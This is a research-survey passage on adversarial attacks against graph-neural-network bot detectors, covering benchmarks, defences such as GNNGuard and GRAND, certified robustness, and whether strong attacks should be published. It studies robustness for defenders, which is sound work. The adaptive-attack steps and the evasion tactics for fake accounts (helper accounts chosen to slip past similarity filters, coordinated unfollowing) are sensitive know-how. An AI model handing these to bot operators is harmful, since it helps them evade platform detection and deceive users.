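*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* re-evaluated seven attacks, counting L¹D-RND, and eight defences on six graphs in over 453,000 experiments. Its protocol fixes several details that earlier papers had left to taste:

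1. Split the data five times at random.
2. For each split, choose the victim model's settings by its accuracy on validation data, and do the same for the attacker's surrogate.
3. Train the victim three times with different seeds.
4. Pick 50 correctly classified targets: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten that the model classifies most confidently, the ten it classifies least confidently, and ten at random.
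5. Attack each target separately, and record the result both with the original model and with one retrained on the altered graph.

The choice of target nodes changed the results a great deal. Earlier studies mostly followed Nettack, which targeted the most confidently classified nodes, the least confidently classified and a random sample. This selection included few nodes with many links, and the average misclassification rate on such nodes was only 5% to 28%, even though the models had no defence. Tuning the attacked model instead of using fixed settings also changed the success of the gradient attack SGA against one type of network by an average of 15 points.

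The ranking of the attacks also depended on whether linked nodes tend to be of the same kind. The table shows the average rank among the seven attacks on undefended models, where 1 is the most damaging.

| Attack | Graphs with high homophily | Graphs with low homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack is the strongest of the seven attacks on citation networks but close to the weakest on the other graphs, where the rule that needs little computation beats it. Bot datasets such as TwiBot-20 have a homophily ratio near what random links would give, so a study that tests a bot detector with Nettack alone may be using one of the weakest attacks for such data.

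Graph size is another obstacle. Only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit on a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, and TwiBot-22 is much larger, with a million accounts.

The protocol lets the model train on the whole graph, which brings back the problem of memorisation for evasion attacks. One of its results also shows how a success rate can mislead. On Chameleon, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages, no attack succeeded against the defence GNNGuard, and the misclassification rate was exactly zero. GNNGuard had deleted every link in the graph, so attacks on links had no effect. Only the model's accuracy without an attack would show how much performance was lost by deleting the links.

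### How the defences work

Mukherjee and colleagues tested three general defences with bot detectors, and each takes a different approach.

GNNGuard compares linked accounts' vectors by cosine similarity in every layer and discards links between dissimilar accounts. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for bot-like traits and one for human-like traits. A bot at (1, 0) and a human at (0.1, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.11, so GNNGuard would cut the link between them, and the bot could not use it to look human.

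During training, GRAND makes several copies of the data, blanks out random features in each, and averages every account's features with those of neighbours at several distances. One network classifies all the copies, and the training objective penalises it when its predictions for the same account differ between copies. The network learns not to rely on any single piece of evidence.

RobustGCN's first layer represents each account as a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance, instead of the fixed numbers other networks use. Later layers give less weight to neighbours with high variance, on the assumption that manipulated accounts tend to have it.

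Adversarial training is more general. The defender attacks the model during training and teaches it to predict the correct labels on the altered graphs. Zheng and colleagues found adversarial training and layer normalisation, a simple rescaling of each node's vector, stronger than the dedicated defences. Under TDGIA, their GAT with adversarial training lost 0.2 points of accuracy on the academic graph, while the undefended GAT lost 11.4. However, the model had trained against attacks similar to those in the test, and no attacker tried to exploit how it was trained.

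### Why only adaptive attacks test a defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. In the GNNGuard example, an attacker who knows about the filter would not use the human at (0.1, 0.9). A helper account at (0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 0.71 to the bot, which may be enough to keep the link, and it still adds human traits. An attack designed without knowledge of the filter uses its budget on links that GNNGuard discards, which makes the defence look more robust than it is.

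Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and attacked seven of them, including GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN. They chose the seven before running any experiment, and tuned each defence so as not to dismiss it for poor settings. The attacks went roughly as follows:

1. Work out which property the defence relies on.
2. Try cheap attacks, such as testing every single link change or reusing changes that fooled a similar model.
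3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself, not on a surrogate.
4. If part of the defence gives no usable gradient, replace that part with a smooth approximation while searching for links.
5. Choose an objective that doesn't waste budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies.
6. Tune the attack's settings, then test the chosen links on the original, intact defence.

SVD-GCN, one of the seven defences, simplifies the graph to its broad patterns before classifying it. Nettack fails against it because the simplification removes most of the links Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of each possible link would survive the simplification and weighted the attack's gradient accordingly. With changes equal to 2% of the links, their attack reduced accuracy on the citation network Cora ML to below 24%. They took three days to build the first working version,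 but only half an hour to build an attack against a simpler defence, which deletes links between dissimilar nodes once before training.

Adaptive attacks lowered the seven defences' robustness scores by an average of 40% compared with the usual attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN against attacks on overall accuracy. GRAND and a defence that combines neighbours using a kind of median kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their papers had reported.

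Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard and GRAND. A filter can screen out suspicious links but can't restore deleted ones. This matters for fake accounts because an operator can make them unfollow each other without anyone else's approval.

GNNGuard was the best defence in the 2026 re-evaluation, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, where attacks that changed one link flipped the predictions for only about 5% of targets. The paper excludes attacks built to get around a particular defence, on the grounds that real attackers don't know the defence. It also ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found little difference, but Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that applying a standard gradient attack to a defended model can still give a weak attack. GNNGuard therefore stops attackers who are unaware of it, but it is doubtful that it stops those who know about it.

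A platform can't count on attackers staying unaware of how its detector works. Operators have years to experiment, and a detector that works only while its design is secret fails as soon as someone leaks or guesses the design. Zheng and colleagues cite the same principle from cryptography. An operator can also learn by accident, when some of its fake accounts unfollow the others and happen to survive.

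The same reasoning limits what earlier tests of bot detectors showed. When BOCLOAK hid most of its targets despite a defence, that defence had plainly failed. RobustGCN did reduce BOCLOAK's success on BotSim-24, but nobody had redesigned the attack to get around RobustGCN, so the apparent protection may disappear once somebody does.

### Adaptive attacks on newer models

Gradient attacks did not run on graph transformers, in which every node can attend to every other node, so these models seemed hard to attack. Some use the number of steps between two nodes as an input, a whole number that jumps when a link appears. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* replaced such parts with smooth versions that match the originals on any real graph. For example, if a transformer has one learned vector for nodes with three links and another for nodes with four, the smooth version gives a node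 with 3.4 links 60% of the first vector plus 40% of the second.

The study attacked five transformers on fake news data, where each graph is a tree of people who retweeted an article. Its node injection attack could add users from other trees, but the result had to be a valid retweet tree. Changing 2% of the links halved the accuracy of some models. One transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust.

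On another dataset, however, the adaptive attack on SAN did worse than changes planned on a plain GCN. An adaptive attack isn't necessarily strong, so the study reports the strongest result among nine attacks.

Adversarial training with these attacks made one of the most fragile transformers much more robust but hardly helped a GCN, probably because a GCN averages over each node's neighbours by a fixed rule, whereas a transformer can learn to ignore some of them. Relational graph transformers and other attention-based bot detectors might benefit too, though the fake news experiments don't test them.

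Attacks can only give an upper bound on a detector's robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. For example, Akhondzadeh and colleagues' EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack, and it improves with more computing time. It starts with many random sets of link changes, runs the model on each, keeps the best, combines pairs of them, changes a few links at random, and repeats. An attack can show that a detector is fragile, but a high robustness score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right attack.

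### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness, by contrast, gives a lower bound on a detector's robustness. *Countering adversarial perturbations in graphs using error correcting codes* (2024) describes a certificate as a perturbation size below which no attack can change the classifier's output.

The usual method is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many random copies of the graph, classifies the account in each, and takes the majority vote. In a simple version, each copy keeps every link with a probability of 10%. Suppose the detector calls an account fake in a share $q$ of the copies, and the attacker then adds $r$ links. With probability $0.9^r$ a copy contains none of the new links, and such a copy looks exactly like one made from the original graph. The share of votes for "fake" after the attack is therefore at least

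$$q \times 0.9^{\,r}$$

With $q = 0.95$, this is 0.505 for six added links and 0.454 for seven, so the account stays classified as fake whichever six links the attacker adds. Defenders estimate $q$ from a finite number of copies, so they use a cautious value.

However, each copy lacks 90% of the evidence from links. An account with four links keeps none of them in about two thirds of the copies, so the vote depends largely on the account's own features. If each copy keeps half of the links, the detector has more evidence, but the bound for one added link is 0.475, which is too low for the certificate to guarantee anything. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a method without randomness, which divides the links into fixed groups and classifies each group separately. If 21 groups vote 18 to 3 for "fake" and each added link can affect only one group, seven added links can't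 overturn the majority. Using more groups protects against more added links, but each group then contains less of the graph. The error-correcting method tries to ease the trade-off by repairing the input first, so that it needs less smoothing.

A certificate holds only for the changes it covers. A guarantee against six added links doesn't apply if the operator adds a seventh or also rewrites the account's biography. A certificate also guarantees that the detector's answer will stay the same even if that answer is wrong, so a bot that the detector misses can be certified as a real user. If operators have already altered the graph when a platform computes certificates, the platform certifies the altered answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues built a version of EvA to make certificates less effective.

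For fake accounts, a certificate's usefulness depends on which links it counts. An operator can add six follows in a minute, but gaining six follow-backs depends on real users. A detector could ignore the links that the operator fully controls and apply its guarantee to the others, though it would then lose whatever those follows reveal.

### Should researchers publish strong attacks?

The argument for publishing attacks is that defenders learn more from them than attackers do. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that a model that withstands an attacker with complete knowledge is less likely to be vulnerable to a real one. They also argue that real attackers can hardly use the method because they lack that knowledge. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* makes the same argument. Zheng and colleagues add that public attacks make secret ones less valuable, but acknowledge that a benchmark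 could help people design destructive attacks.

The argument about complete knowledge is weaker for attacks on bot detectors, because RoBCTRL and BOCLOAK assume no access to the detector's parameters. The more closely an attack follows the limits that bot operators face, the better it measures a detector's robustness, but the more it could help those operators. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their work as diagnostic and say they release no tools for large-scale misuse, although their preprint links to an implementation.

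Published attacks are of limited use to operators of fake accounts for now, because they need a labelled graph that operators don't have and most produce only feature vectors. An attack that produced finished profiles, posts and a schedule of friend requests, and was tested against a platform's current detector, would pose a greater risk. Researchers could publish the method and scores for such an attack but give the generated accounts only to the platforms concerned. For attacks on recorded data, withholding code would mainly hurt other researchers, who could not check the results or test new defences against the attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test that any new defence should pass, but warned that passing it proves little.

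Platforms can run most of the tests that outsiders can't. A platform has access to its own detector, so it can run white-box attacks and query-heavy searches like EvA without risking any accounts. It can use the acceptance rates in its logs to penalize the simulated attacker for each refused request. It can rerun the attack with and without private signals such as IP addresses to measure how much of its protection comes from the graph. Fakes that human investigators found by other means would give it an estimate of $c$ that doesn't depend on what the detector caught.

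A platform could publish a curve of the share of fake accounts caught against the cost to the accounts' operator, along with the false alarm rate. This would allow comparisons between platforms and over time without revealing which signals the detector uses. The curve would be only as good as the attacks used to produce it, so an outside team with access to the detector should design some of them.
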